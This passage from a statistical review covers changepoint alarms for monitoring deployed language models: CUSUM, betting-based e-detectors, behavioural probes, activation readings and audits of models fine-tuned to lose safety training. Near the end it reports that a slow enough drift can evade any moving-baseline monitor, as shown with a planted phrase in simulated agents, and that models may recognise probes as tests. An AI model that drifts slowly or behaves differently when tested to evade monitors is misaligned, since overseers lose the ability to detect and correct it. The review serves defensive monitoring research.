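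Wu and Apley (2025), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, study the pooled statistic of Zhang and colleagues, which tracks a weighted average of recent scores. In one experiment they trained a linear model on 2,000 simulated observations and aimed for a false alarm rate of 0.1% at each new observation. The original method, which fits the model to half the data and sets the threshold from the other half, had a false alarm rate above 6%. A threshold for the most extreme 0.1% of values is hard to estimate from only 1,000 values, and Wu and Apley advise using at least 10,000. Their bootstrap, which refits the model many times to allow for errors in the estimated parameters, kept the rate close to 0.1%.

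They also monitored a neural network trained to predict the motion of an oscillator. The network only approximated the physics, but the method still detected changes in the physical parameters. This is encouraging for using pooled scores with neural networks and imperfect models, although the experiment doesn't test the scan.

Similar methods appear in medicine and general-purpose software. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes how to monitor models that predict medical risks, even when doctors' treatments alter the outcomes. The method accumulates scores over time, measures their size with the L1 norm and sets thresholds by resampling outcomes. *gridcp* (2026), a Python package for detecting changes in incoming data, can combine evidence across components with a sum or a maximum. According to its documentation, neither rule is best for every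 change.

In a follow-up relevant to the time-series failure, *Probability Metrics for Statistical Learning and Inference*, Liu (2021) extends the linear statistic to a model in which only some parameters are of interest and the rest are unknown but don't change. The extension uses a modified score that is insensitive to small errors in the other parameters. It also estimates the scale of the scores from their squares and products over the whole record, instead of from the curvature in each part. By our calculation, this would reduce the statistic for the missing rare event from about 1,000 to 1.1. Liu derives the statistic's limiting distribution when nothing has changed, but reports no experiments with it.

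## From one test on stored data to a running alarm

False alarms accumulate when an operator repeats a test designed for stored data. If the test has a 5% false alarm rate on each day's fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% within two weeks and 99% within three months. False alarms still accumulate, but more slowly, if the operator reruns the test every day on one growing record, because each record mostly repeats the one before. A stricter daily rate only delays false alarms. Keeping the chance of one to 5% over a year of independent daily tests requires a daily rate of 0.014%, and the chance keeps rising after that year.

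Chen, Wang and Samworth (2020) point out in *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection* that storage and computing time can also become prohibitive. They call a method online only if the memory and computation it needs for each new observation don't depend on how many came before. The combined test doesn't meet this requirement, because it rereads the whole record each time it runs.

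### Average run length and detection delay

Most running alarms will eventually go off even if nothing changes, so their designers control the average run length, which is the expected time until such a false alarm. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate on fresh data has an average run length of 20 days. The detection delay is the expected time between a change and the alarm. It can depend on when the change happens and on the data just before it, so theorists often use the worst case over both.

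A false alarm can come early even when the average run length is long. *Sequential Multi-Sensor Change-Point Detection* (Xie and Siegmund, 2013) shows that the time to a false alarm is approximately exponentially distributed for the rules it studies. With an average run length of 5,000 observations, the chance of a false alarm is therefore about 18% in the first 1,000 observations and 63% in the first 5,000.

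### Page's CUSUM

The standard running alarm for a single stream is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It adds up the evidence for a change and returns to zero whenever the total becomes negative. For Gaussian observations with variance 1 whose mean may rise from 0 to b, the evidence from an observation X is its log-likelihood ratio, b(X − b/2), and the update is

Yₜ = max(Yₜ₋₁ + b(Xₜ − b/2), 0)

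In the example below, the mean rises from 0 to 1 after the fifth observation. With b = 1, each step adds the observation minus 0.5, which averages −0.5 before the change and +0.5 after it.

| Observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Value minus 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
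| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

With a threshold of 4, the alarm goes off at observation 10, a delay of five observations. The CUSUM was last at zero at observation 5, which is a natural estimate of the changepoint. The operator needs to store only one number, yet the CUSUM always equals the largest log-likelihood ratio over all possible starting points for the change.

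A threshold of 4 gives an average run length of about 335 observations and an average delay of about eight. Raising the threshold to 5 increases the average run length to about 930 but adds only two observations to the delay. In general, the average run length grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows linearly. *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris and Sokolov, 2014) gives the best possible worst-case delay as the logarithm of the average run length divided by the information per observation, plus a bounded term. For a shift of b standard deviations, the information is b²/2, so a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

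The CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay of any rule with the same average run length, but only if the operator knows the distributions before and after the change. With many parameters, the operator also has to know which ones will change.

### The mixture procedure

The simplest way to extend CUSUM to many streams is to run one on each and raise an alarm when any of them crosses its threshold. This works well if one stream changes but poorly if many do. Mei proposed adding up the CUSUMs instead, but the sum includes noise from every unaffected stream, and each CUSUM can place the change at a different time.

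Xie and Siegmund's mixture procedure assumes that each stream has a probability p₀ of being affected. For each possible changepoint, let U be the sum of a stream's observations since then, divided by the square root of their number, or zero if the sum is negative. The stream contributes

log(1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(U²/2))

The procedure adds up these contributions, takes the largest total over possible recent changepoints and compares it with a threshold. If p₀ is 1, each stream contributes U²/2, so the total is half the sum of squares, as in the linear statistic. A smaller p₀ reduces the weight of weak evidence. With p₀ = 0.1, a stream with U = 1 contributes 0.06 and one with U = 4 contributes 5.7. The second contribution is about 90 times the first, compared with 16 times when p₀ is 1.

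Xie and Siegmund simulated 100 streams in which the mean of each affected stream rose by one standard deviation. With an average run length of about 5,000 for every rule, these were the average delays:

| Affected streams | Largest single stream | Mixture, p₀ = 0.1 | Full pooling, p₀ = 1 | Sum of CUSUMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 31.6 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 18.7 | 23.0 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 9.6 |
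| 30 | 9.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The mixture was best or close to best except when a single stream changed. The assumed share of affected streams, p₀, was set to 10%, but the mixture still worked well when the true share was 3% or 100%. Fellouris and Sokolov explain this robustness by proving that, for any choice of p₀, the extra delay from not knowing which streams are affected stays bounded as the average run length grows. They conclude that p₀ shouldn't be read as the proportion of affected streams. Their proof covers a fixed number of streams, so the bound could still be large when there are many.

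Xie and Siegmund also ran two mixtures in parallel, with p₀ set to 0.02 and 0.33, and raised an alarm if either crossed its threshold. This design resembles the combined test, and it too uses a Bonferroni correction for the two thresholds. With 400 streams, the pair detected a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in a single stream after 17.8 observations, compared with 23.3 for one mixture with p₀ = 0.1. For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in 160 streams, the pair took 12.3 observations and the single mixture took 14.4.

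The procedure considers only changepoints in a recent window, which was 200 observations long in these simulations. This limits the memory it needs, but a change too weak to detect within 200 observations may be missed for a very long time.

### The ocd algorithm

Chen, Wang and Samworth's algorithm, ocd (online changepoint detection), needs no fixed window. The operator sets only the smallest change to look for. The algorithm runs a CUSUM on every parameter for a range of assumed upward and downward shifts, and combines the results into three statistics.

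The diagonal statistic is the largest of these CUSUMs. It is best at detecting a change concentrated in one parameter.

The off-diagonal statistics use each CUSUM to estimate when the change happened. In the example above, the CUSUM was last at zero five observations before the alarm. The algorithm therefore sums the last five observations of each of the other parameters, divides each sum by √5, squares the results and adds them up. It repeats this for every CUSUM and keeps the largest total. The dense version includes all the other parameters, while the sparse version includes only those whose scaled sums exceed √(2 log d) in absolute value, which is about 3 for 100 parameters.

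An alarm goes off when any of the three statistics crosses its threshold. The operator sets the thresholds together by simulation, so that the whole procedure has the intended average run length.

#### How long it takes

Let ‖Δ‖ be the overall size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared shifts in units of noise. Chen and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors and for small changes of about the size the operator assumed, the average delay of a slightly modified version is at most of order

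√d / ‖Δ‖² for a dense change

p / ‖Δ‖² for a sparse change

These rates match the detection boundary for stored data. When the mean before the change is known, t observations after the change give a signal strength of t‖Δ‖². Setting this equal to √d or p and solving for t yields the two delays. The bound on the worst-case delay is weaker because it grows with p even for dense changes.

In simulations with 100 parameters, an average run length of 5,000 and ‖Δ‖ = 1, each statistic took this many observations on average to cross its threshold:

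| Changed parameters | Diagonal | Off-diagonal, dense | Off-diagonal, sparse | First of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.6 | 74.4 | 47.4 | 39.1 |
| 10 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 52.4 | 50.4 |
| 100 | 169.9 | 75.2 | 94.9 | 73.1 |

The last column can't be larger than the others, because it records whichever statistic crossed first. But the thresholds already allow for running all three together, so the table shows that this protection adds little delay. Chen and colleagues also tested the algorithm with a minimum change size four times too large or too small, and the delay with ten changed parameters stayed between 46.5 and 54.5.

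They then compared ocd with the mixture procedure, which used a window of 200. When 44 of 2,000 parameters changed and ‖Δ‖ was 1, ocd detected the change after 136 observations and the mixture after 149. Halving ‖Δ‖ to 0.5 raised the delays to 479 for ocd and 2,946 for the mixture. When all 2,000 parameters changed and ‖Δ‖ was 0.5, the mixture took 4,669 observations, slightly less than the 5,000 it would take on average to raise a false alarm.

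#### Memory and the baseline

The memory ocd needs doesn't grow with time, but it grows as d² log d, where d is the number of parameters. It could need to store about 22 million numbers for 1,000 parameters, which is easy, but about 40 trillion for a million parameters. In practice, many of the CUSUMs last returned to zero at the same time, which reduces the storage, but an operator would still have to condense the gradients of a large network into far fewer numbers before running ocd.

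The theory also assumes that the operator knows the mean before the change. To apply ocd to a model's scores, an operator could fit the model once to a reference record and then fix its parameters, so that later scores would average zero until something changed. But estimating θ from n₀ reference observations leaves a small error in every parameter, and together these errors look like a dense change of size √(d/n₀).

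With 100 parameters and 1,000 reference observations, that is a change of size 0.32. We calculate from the simulated delays that it would set off the alarm after about 700 observations instead of the intended 5,000. An operator would need tens of thousands of reference observations to make this effect small.

Chen and colleagues also tested ocd on recordings from 39 seismic sensors in California. They estimated the baseline from the first four minutes and set the average run length to one day. The dense statistic triggered an alarm 9.8 seconds after a small earthquake about 50 km away. Seismic waves travel at up to 6 km per second, so they took at least 8.3 of those seconds to arrive.

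### Alarms built from bets

Another kind of alarm measures evidence as the wealth of an imaginary bettor who bets that something has changed. The bettor starts with one dollar and can never bet more than they have. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the bettor's expected wealth is at most one dollar, whenever they stop. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching 20 dollars is then at most 1/20. An operator who raises the alarm at 20 dollars can therefore check after every observation, stop at any time and still keep the overall probability of a false alarm within 5%. Statisticians call this record of wealth an e-process.

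Suppose the bettor always stakes 20% of their wealth on heads. Each head multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and each tail by 0.8, so a fair coin leaves the expected wealth unchanged. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.02 per toss, and reaching 20 dollars takes about 150 tosses.

Betting that a coin is biased works well for testing whether it was biased from the start, but badly for detecting a later change. A bettor who starts with a dollar and bets against a fair coin for 1,000 tosses typically ends up with about a billionth of a dollar. If the coin then became biased, the bettor would need about another 1,000 tosses to recover the original dollar.

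Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bettor with a new dollar at every observation. The alarm goes off when the bettors' total wealth, or alternatively the largest individual wealth, reaches a threshold. If everyone makes the same bets, the operator can track the total M with one multiplication per observation:

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) × (return on the bet at time t)

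The guarantee has a short proof. If nothing has changed, the expected total when the alarm goes off is at most the expected number of dollars paid in, which is the average run length. With a threshold of 5,000 dollars, the total at the alarm is at least 5,000, so the average run length is at least 5,000. The bets must be fair, but the data need not be Gaussian and the samples need not be large. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reports that this gave many problems without a parametric model their first alarm with a provable average run length.

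With an alarm threshold of 20 dollars, a single bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, but a succession of bettors is guaranteed only an average run length of at least 20 observations. An operator can limit the succession's chance of ever raising a false alarm by dividing a single dollar among all the starting times, but later bettors then start with less. Shin and colleagues note that, under such a guarantee, the detection delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time of the change.

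Betting also helps when the operator doesn't know whether a change will be sparse or dense. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that a weighted average of several valid alarms of this kind is also valid. An operator can therefore average the wealth of a strategy that bets on a few parameters with the wealth of one that bets on all of them. The average is at least half the larger wealth, so the added delay is at most about the time the better strategy needs to double its wealth.

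### An auditing test for language models

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a single bettor to compare a current model with an approved baseline. They send each prompt to both models and score both answers from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network φ, which they retrain as results come in, learns to tell the two sets of scores apart. If the baseline's answer scores b and the current model's answer scores b′, the wealth is multiplied by

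(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

The network learns only from earlier prompts, so it can't adjust a bet after seeing the result. The tolerance ε allows for differences too small to matter. It is the largest gap allowed between any permitted network's average outputs on the two models' scores. If the true gap is at most ε, the expected multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1.

The main experiment used three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Fine-tuning on unsafe answers removed their safety training, and ten versions of each model were saved during the process. With zero tolerance, a 5% false alarm rate and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. Versions that had changed more needed fewer prompts, often only hundreds. In a separate comparison of translation quality, 100 prompts were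 enough in nearly every run to distinguish Llama 3 from a much better translation model.

When Richter and colleagues compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% throughout 4,000 prompts. They ran this check 24 times per model, so a rate below 5% means at most one false alarm per model. This is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the mathematical guarantee.

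With a positive tolerance ε, the test raised a false alarm in 3 of 24 runs for one fine-tuned model at two tolerance settings. Richter and colleagues calculate a probability of at most 8.6%, the chance of exactly three false alarms at a true rate of 5%. The chance of three or more is about 12%, so bad luck is a reasonable explanation. Choosing ε is a more serious difficulty. Their estimate of the distance between two models kept rising as they trained the network on more data, so the same ε could be strict or lenient depending on how the operator estimated that distance.

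The test needs continued access to the baseline and a reliable score for the behaviour. Richter and colleagues say it isn't designed to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a rare phrase triggers. The test's guarantee covers one comparison, however long that lasts, so an auditor who repeats the test for each new version needs a stricter significance level each time.

### Betting on a single stream

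Often there is no second stream to compare with. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small calibration set of examples from before the change. At each step, a classifier trained on earlier data scores the new observation, and the return on a bet depends on how far this score exceeds the calibration set's average. The alarm uses the total wealth of a succession of bettors.

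One strategy is designed for dense changes and another for sparse ones. The dense strategy uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text or image. It estimates the changepoint with a statistic of the same form as the linear statistic. In the sparse strategy, a language model generates yes-or-no questions about the data, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. A scan based on Enikeeva and Harchaoui's work then searches for a change in the answers to at most four of these questions.

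The experiments support this pairing. When the share of restaurant reviews mentioning atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%, the sparse strategy was the fastest practical method. When a hospital updated the AI system that drafts its clinical notes, the drafts changed in structure and length, and the dense strategy was faster. Averaging the two strategies was fastest or close to fastest in every experiment. The hospital's staff found the sparse strategy more useful, however, because its questions indicated what had changed. Zhou and colleagues built the hospital data streams by drawing from notes written before and after a known update, so they have not yet shown that the method works in live use.

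Their guarantee on the average run length holds only as the calibration set grows. In their experiments, 30 examples were enough, and the measured run lengths were consistent with the intended ones or longer. But 30 may be too few for very long run lengths, because every bet uses the same examples. If a classifier's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average over 30 examples is typically off by about 0.04. By our calculation, a bettor who kept using one classifier and happened to benefit from this error could reach 5,000 dollars in about 650 observations, even with no change in the data. Retraining the classifier probably averages out some of the error, but a larger calibration set would be safer.

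### Gradual change

The methods so far test for jumps. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) adapts the mixture procedure to streams whose means start to rise or fall steadily. The adapted procedure weights each observation in proportion to the time since the supposed start of the drift, because the shift grows over time.

Taking differences between successive observations turns the start of a steady rise into a jump to a constant positive mean, which seems simpler to detect, but it also doubles the variance of the noise. Cao and colleagues found that this made a clear trend in simulated aircraft-engine data almost invisible. An ordinary CUSUM on the original data rose reasonably fast but gave a poor estimate of when the trend began.

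As a change gets weaker, the detection delay grows more slowly for a steady drift than for a jump. If a mean rises by c standard deviations per observation, the accumulated evidence after t observations is about c²t³/6, so reaching a threshold h takes about (6h/c²)^(1/3) observations. For a single stream with h = 8.5, a drift of 0.01 per observation takes about 80 observations to detect, and one of 0.001 takes about 370. This tenfold reduction in drift multiplies the delay by less than five, compared with 100 for a tenfold reduction in the size of a jump. A procedure that uses only the last 200 observations would still miss the slower drift.

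### Systems that are meant to change

All these alarms compare new data with a fixed baseline. A system that keeps learning should move away from its baseline, so an alarm that works correctly will eventually go off. Updating the baseline with recent data can prevent this, but it also makes harmful changes part of the baseline.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) demonstrates both problems with five simulated AI agents that answer 50 questions and learn from one another. The correct answers to ten of the questions change over time. Agents that never replaced a stored answer fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten, no better than guessing, so learning was necessary.

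The monitor condensed all the agents' answers into one number per step and raised an alarm when that number was too many standard deviations from its average over a reference period. The monitor repeatedly raised alarms as the agents learned when the reference period was fixed, but raised few when it was always the most recent 200 steps.

Helm and colleagues then made one agent answer with a planted phrase more and more often, until it did so 75% of the time. When this increase took ten steps, the monitor with the moving baseline detected it easily. When it took 800 steps, the monitor's readings stayed mostly within the limits, even though the other agents' accuracy fell and remained lower.

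A moving baseline can detect a sudden, lasting shift only until all the reference data comes from after the shift. It follows slow drift closely. If a mean rises by 0.001 standard deviations per step, the average of the last 200 steps lags by only 0.1 standard deviations. A CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation subtracts 0.5 at every step, so it would accumulate nothing. One designed for smaller shifts might detect this drift, but an attacker could make the drift even slower. With a fixed baseline, the same drift takes about 370 observations to detect.

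Helm and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, attackers can evade any moving baseline of this kind by acting slowly enough. They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect every attacker. The proof assumes that values of the monitored number are independent and identically distributed when nothing is wrong, but they acknowledge that this wasn't true in their simulation. They also computed the monitored number from the complete record, including later steps, so the experiment wasn't a live test.

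The conjecture is plausible for a monitor that tracks only how much a system has changed, because harmful and legitimate changes can be the same size. The problem is smaller if the operator can measure something that learning should not change. In this experiment, 40 of the 50 questions had answers that never changed, so a fixed baseline for accuracy on those questions could have detected harm without penalising the agents for learning. For behaviour that may legitimately change a little, an operator can keep a fixed baseline with a tolerance, as in the auditing test, and replace it only after people have reviewed and approved the new behaviour. This limits how far a slow drift can go between reviews, but a reviewer who approves each small step could still accept a large total change, so it is worth keeping the original baseline for comparison as well.

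## What to measure in a deployed model

The tests in the earlier sections take a list of numbers for each observation and look for a lasting change in their averages. An operator can run them on gradients, a network's internal activity or ratings of a chatbot's answers, as long as the numbers have a stable distribution when nothing has changed. The choice of numbers determines which changes the tests can find. If a change does not alter any of their averages, the linear and scan statistics will generally miss it, however much data the operator collects.

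### Gradients, activations and answers

A language model offers three main candidates:

| | Gradients of the log-likelihood | Activations along trait directions | Scores on behavioural probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights, and real outcomes to compare with predictions | Internal activations | Permission to send prompts |
| Number of components | One per parameter, up to billions | A handful | Usually tens |
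| Main source of noise | Variation between observations | Variation between training runs | Randomness in the answers |
| Meaning of an alarm | Other parameter values now fit better | The model processes the same prompts differently | The model answers the same questions differently |

Gradients cover every parameter, and nobody has to list the behaviours of interest in advance. But they have to be computed on text that the model didn't write. If a model samples replies directly from its own probabilities, its gradients on those replies average zero, because the replies follow the same probabilities that the gradients are computed from. Retraining doesn't change this, so a company that computed a chatbot's gradients on the chatbot's own replies would detect nothing. The company could instead use the approved copy of the model to compute gradients on the current copy's replies. These average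 zero while the copies are identical and generally move away from zero once they differ.

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) reduce them to seven readings, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they give the original model instructions that express the trait and instructions that contradict it, and use the difference between the two average activations as the trait's direction. They then run 115 neutral prompts through each later version of the model and measure how far its average activation has moved along each direction.

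These readings involve no random sampling, so two identical copies give practically the same seven numbers, and almost any retraining produces a detectable change. It is therefore more useful to compare a change with those caused by harmless retraining. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, took the same readings on models fine-tuned on medical advice. In one model, training on correct advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, even though the correct advice had not made the model's behaviour less aligned. On some traits, readings from two training runs that differed only in their random starting point could differ by about 20% of the full effect. Choosing different test prompts changed the readings by only 1 to 3%, so error bars based on the prompts alone would be far too narrow.

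Nghiem and colleagues deal with harmless change by training a predictor on fine-tuning runs whose behaviour they had already measured. The predictor uses the seven readings to estimate how often a model gives misaligned answers. On 468 saved versions from new datasets, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. With seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, it missed 37% of the dangerous versions, and with seven random directions it missed 44%. This is good evidence that the choice of directions matters, not just their number. But the predictor didn't transfer reliably. On a larger model, the same kind of predictor missed every dangerous version until the researchers recalibrated it with that model's data, after which it missed 16%.

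Behavioural probes need the least access to the model, and their alarms are the easiest to interpret. Kaplan writes 30 questions about a behaviour, such as whether the model seeks more resources than its task needs, and has another model paraphrase each question six ways. A separate language model labels every answer as aligned or not. To measure the noise, Kaplan put all the questions to each version twice. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

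The labelling model accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from randomness in the answers. Adding questions therefore improves precision more than improving the labelling model does. The paraphrases help less than their number suggests, because answers to the same question tend to agree, so Kaplan counts 30 independent questions rather than 180. With 30 questions, the smallest change the method could detect was about 3 points in a model that gave the aligned answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more.

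Very rare behaviours make poor components because detecting a change in their rates takes many samples. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version. An operator who tests only the default setting could also miss a change. One fine-tuned model looked unchanged when it reasoned before answering, but its rate of aligned answers was 30 percentage points lower with reasoning switched off.

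### Learning models and frozen models

If a model keeps learning after release, its parameters can change, so the operator needs to know whether it still behaves as approved. The best comparison keeps the inputs fixed and changes only the version of the model. The operator can use any of the three vectors, provided he or she computes the gradients with the approved copy.

A frozen model's weights don't change, so its answers to fixed probes can change only if something around it does, such as its standing instructions, its sampling settings or the software on the server. Gradients on new data then show when that data no longer matches what the model learned.

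Zhang and colleagues developed their method for this second situation. They compute the score sₜ of each new observation at the frozen parameter values and keep a moving average that gradually forgets old data:

zₜ = λsₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

With λ = 0.001, about 63% of the weight falls on the latest 1,000 observations. They then measure how far this average is from its usual value:

Tₜ² = (zₜ − s̄)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (zₜ − s̄)

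Here s̄ is the average score in a reference period and Σ̂ is the covariance matrix of the scores in the training data. Like the linear statistic, Tₜ² pools all the parameters. It doesn't search over changepoints, and each new observation needs only one gradient. The alarm goes off when Tₜ² exceeds a limit that it rarely exceeded in the reference period.

Zhang and colleagues' main example uses 196,587 credit-card customers of a large financial company. The models predict whether a customer will default within nine months of opening an account. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on data from 2003 to 2005, set the limits on data from 2006 and monitored the period from January 2007 to August 2008. For the logistic regression, the score chart signalled consistently from about March 2007. A similar chart of the classification error rate signalled consistently only from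 about January 2008, after the stock market had begun to fall. The neural network gave very similar results.

In a logistic regression, the raw score for the intercept is the actual outcome minus the predicted probability of default, apart from the extra weight that Zhang and colleagues gave to defaults. Their chart of this score showed no clear upward drift, so comparing total defaults with predictions would probably have missed the change. After they used the inverse information matrix to separate the parameters, the chart for the intercept rose steadily. Applicants with the same characteristics had become more likely to default, while a risk score from an older model had become less informative.

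In the paper's other examples, scores also did better than error rates, often by a wide margin. In the credit example, however, nobody knows when the true change began, so an early signal could partly reflect a lenient limit. The moving average covers about a week of customers, so a year of reference data contains only around 50 separate readings. The error chart also discarded information by turning each probability into a yes or no, and a chart of the log-likelihood would have been a stronger competitor.

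The method also has to wait for outcomes. A customer who doesn't default enters the data nine months after opening the account, so much of the evidence available in March 2007 came from accounts opened around June 2006. For a language model, the wait depends on which outcome is measured. The next word of a new document is available at once, but names, events and slang keep changing, and a test of a frozen model's predictions would soon raise an alarm about them. It is more useful to an operator to measure whether generated code passes its tests or whether a user corrects an answer.

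### Why the full test does not scale

The test of Liu and colleagues requires an information matrix, a search over subsets of parameters and a correctly specified model. All three requirements are hard to meet for a language model with billions of parameters.

Even an operator who can store the matrix may be unable to detect a change with the linear statistic. Suppose the operator has 1,000 conversations, estimates the scale of the scores from the scores themselves and inverts the matrix only in the directions in which the scores vary. The scores sum to zero, so they span at most 999 directions. In a large model they will usually span all 999, and by our calculation the linear statistic then equals exactly 1,000 at every split, whatever the conversations contain. Adding a constant to the diagonal of the matrix, as Zhang and colleagues do, allows the statistic to differ between splits, but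 the result then depends on the size of the constant.

The scan's threshold is less of an obstacle. With 1,000 observations, the Bonferroni threshold for a single parameter is about 61 in a model with a billion parameters, compared with 29 in a model with 100. But that threshold relies on a tail probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is far too small to check by simulation. The search also takes a lot of computation. The usual rule would set the largest subset at 31,622 parameters, so the scan would have to compute and invert a block of the matrix with a billion entries at every split.

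Language models are also never fully correct. A 1% error in the assumed scale of the scores adds about seven standard deviations to the linear statistic with a million parameters, and would add more than 200 with a billion.

### What reduction does to sparsity

An operator therefore has to shorten the vector, and each way of shortening it changes which drifts are sparse. Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring only some parameters, such as those in the last layer. In Wu and Apley's oscillator experiment, the 33 last-layer parameters, out of about 5,800 in total, were enough. This is less helpful for a language model. A last layer with 4,096 features and a vocabulary of 128,000 word fragments has 524 million weights.

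Many companies fine-tune with low-rank adapters, which add the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix and train only the thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, this leaves 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 17 million. Different pairs of thin matrices can have the same product, so at rank 16 the parameters can move in 256 directions without affecting the model. The information matrix therefore has no inverse. The individual entries of the thin matrices are also partly arbitrary, so a sparse change in them may mean little.

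Random projection replaces the scores with far fewer random mixtures of them. It is the easiest reduction and one of the worst. Reducing a million independent, equally scaled scores to 1,000 random mixtures keeps, on average, only a thousandth of the signal strength. The remaining signal is also no longer sparse.

Well-chosen meaningful features avoid much of this loss. Retraining that moves every weight slightly might change only one behaviour, so the change would be dense in the weights but sparse in the behaviour scores. A change to a few weights could also alter many behaviours. In Nghiem and colleagues' seven readings, a single direction explains 78.6% of the variation in drift between training runs, but it mixes harmlessness, helpfulness, power-seeking and other traits, so a change along it is spread over several readings. That change would be sparse if the operator used the direction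 as a component. With only seven readings, the choice between a linear and a scan statistic makes little difference. The scan is most useful with dozens of components, each of which could plausibly change without the others.

### Changes in prompts and changes in the model

A chatbot's average behaviour depends on what people ask it. Suppose it refuses 20% of medical questions and 2% of all others. If the share of medical questions rises from 10% to 30%, its overall refusal rate rises from 3.8% to 7.4%, even though the model has not changed. A changepoint test on live traffic would correctly detect the increase, but an operator could easily blame the latest update.

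Fixed probes remove this ambiguity because the questions stay the same. But they cover only what their writers thought to ask, and a model may recognise them as tests. Two judge models rated how closely Kaplan's probes resembled test questions, giving an average of 6 out of 7. Answers to the most test-like probes drifted no less than answers to the others, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out the problem. If the chatbot learns from its conversations, the operator also has to keep the probes out of the training data, or the model may learn the expected answers.

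Paired comparisons let an operator use real prompts. Both the approved and the current version answer each prompt, as in the auditing test of Richter and colleagues, and the operator monitors the difference between their scores. If the versions are identical, this difference averages zero whatever people ask. Pairing also removes the noise that comes from the choice of prompts. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 between prompts and 0.2 between repeated answers to the same prompt, the difference between the two versions' scores has a variance of 0.26 when they answer different prompts and 0.08 when they answer the same ones. The operator has to keep the approved version available and run both models.

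The easiest remedy is to condition on the input, for instance by monitoring refusal rates separately for medical and other questions. In the example above, both rates would stay constant. The method fails if the prompts within a category change, as when medical questions shift from vaccines to overdoses. Monitoring the gradients of a model that predicts outcomes from inputs conditions on the input automatically, but only if the model is correct for all the inputs it receives.

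Fixed probes and live traffic are most informative together:

| Fixed probes | Live traffic | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Changed | Different users, prompts or retrieved documents |
| Changed | Changed | The model or its settings |
| Changed | Unchanged | A behaviour that users rarely trigger, or a fault in the measurement |

### The case for monitoring interactions

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should monitor the model's interactions. Each completed interaction includes a prompt, a response and any feedback from a user or a tool. The operator scores it on a property that matters, such as how often users correct the system or how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. An alarm then continuously monitors the sequence of scores.

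Xie would use internal readings only as an optional addition, partly because outside auditors can often see interactions but not activations, and because activations differ from model to model. A stronger reason to monitor interactions is that a deployed system includes more than a model. Xie lists the retrieval system, tools, user feedback and refusal policy among the places where drift can start. If a search tool begins to return outdated pages, answers can get worse with no change to the model's weights, and a monitor of interactions could detect this.

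Xie also points out that interactions depend on one another, because people choose their next prompt after reading the last answer. Treating each conversation as one observation removes much of this dependence, but one user's conversations may still resemble one another.

The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. Kaplan's results support adding internal readings where possible, because those readings shifted in the model whose answers didn't show the change while reasoning was on. However, the same change was visible without internal readings when reasoning was switched off. Interactions are therefore a sensible place for most operators to start, if they also test settings that ordinary users rarely see. Feedback needs particular care, since the users who leave it may differ from those who don't.

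### An illustrative design with 40 scores

The design below is an illustration, and no one has reported running it. A company has an approved version of a chatbot and a current version that it keeps updating. It chooses 20 behaviours, such as refusing dangerous requests, accepting shutdown and correcting a user's mistake. It measures each one with reasoning switched on and with it switched off, which gives 40 scores.

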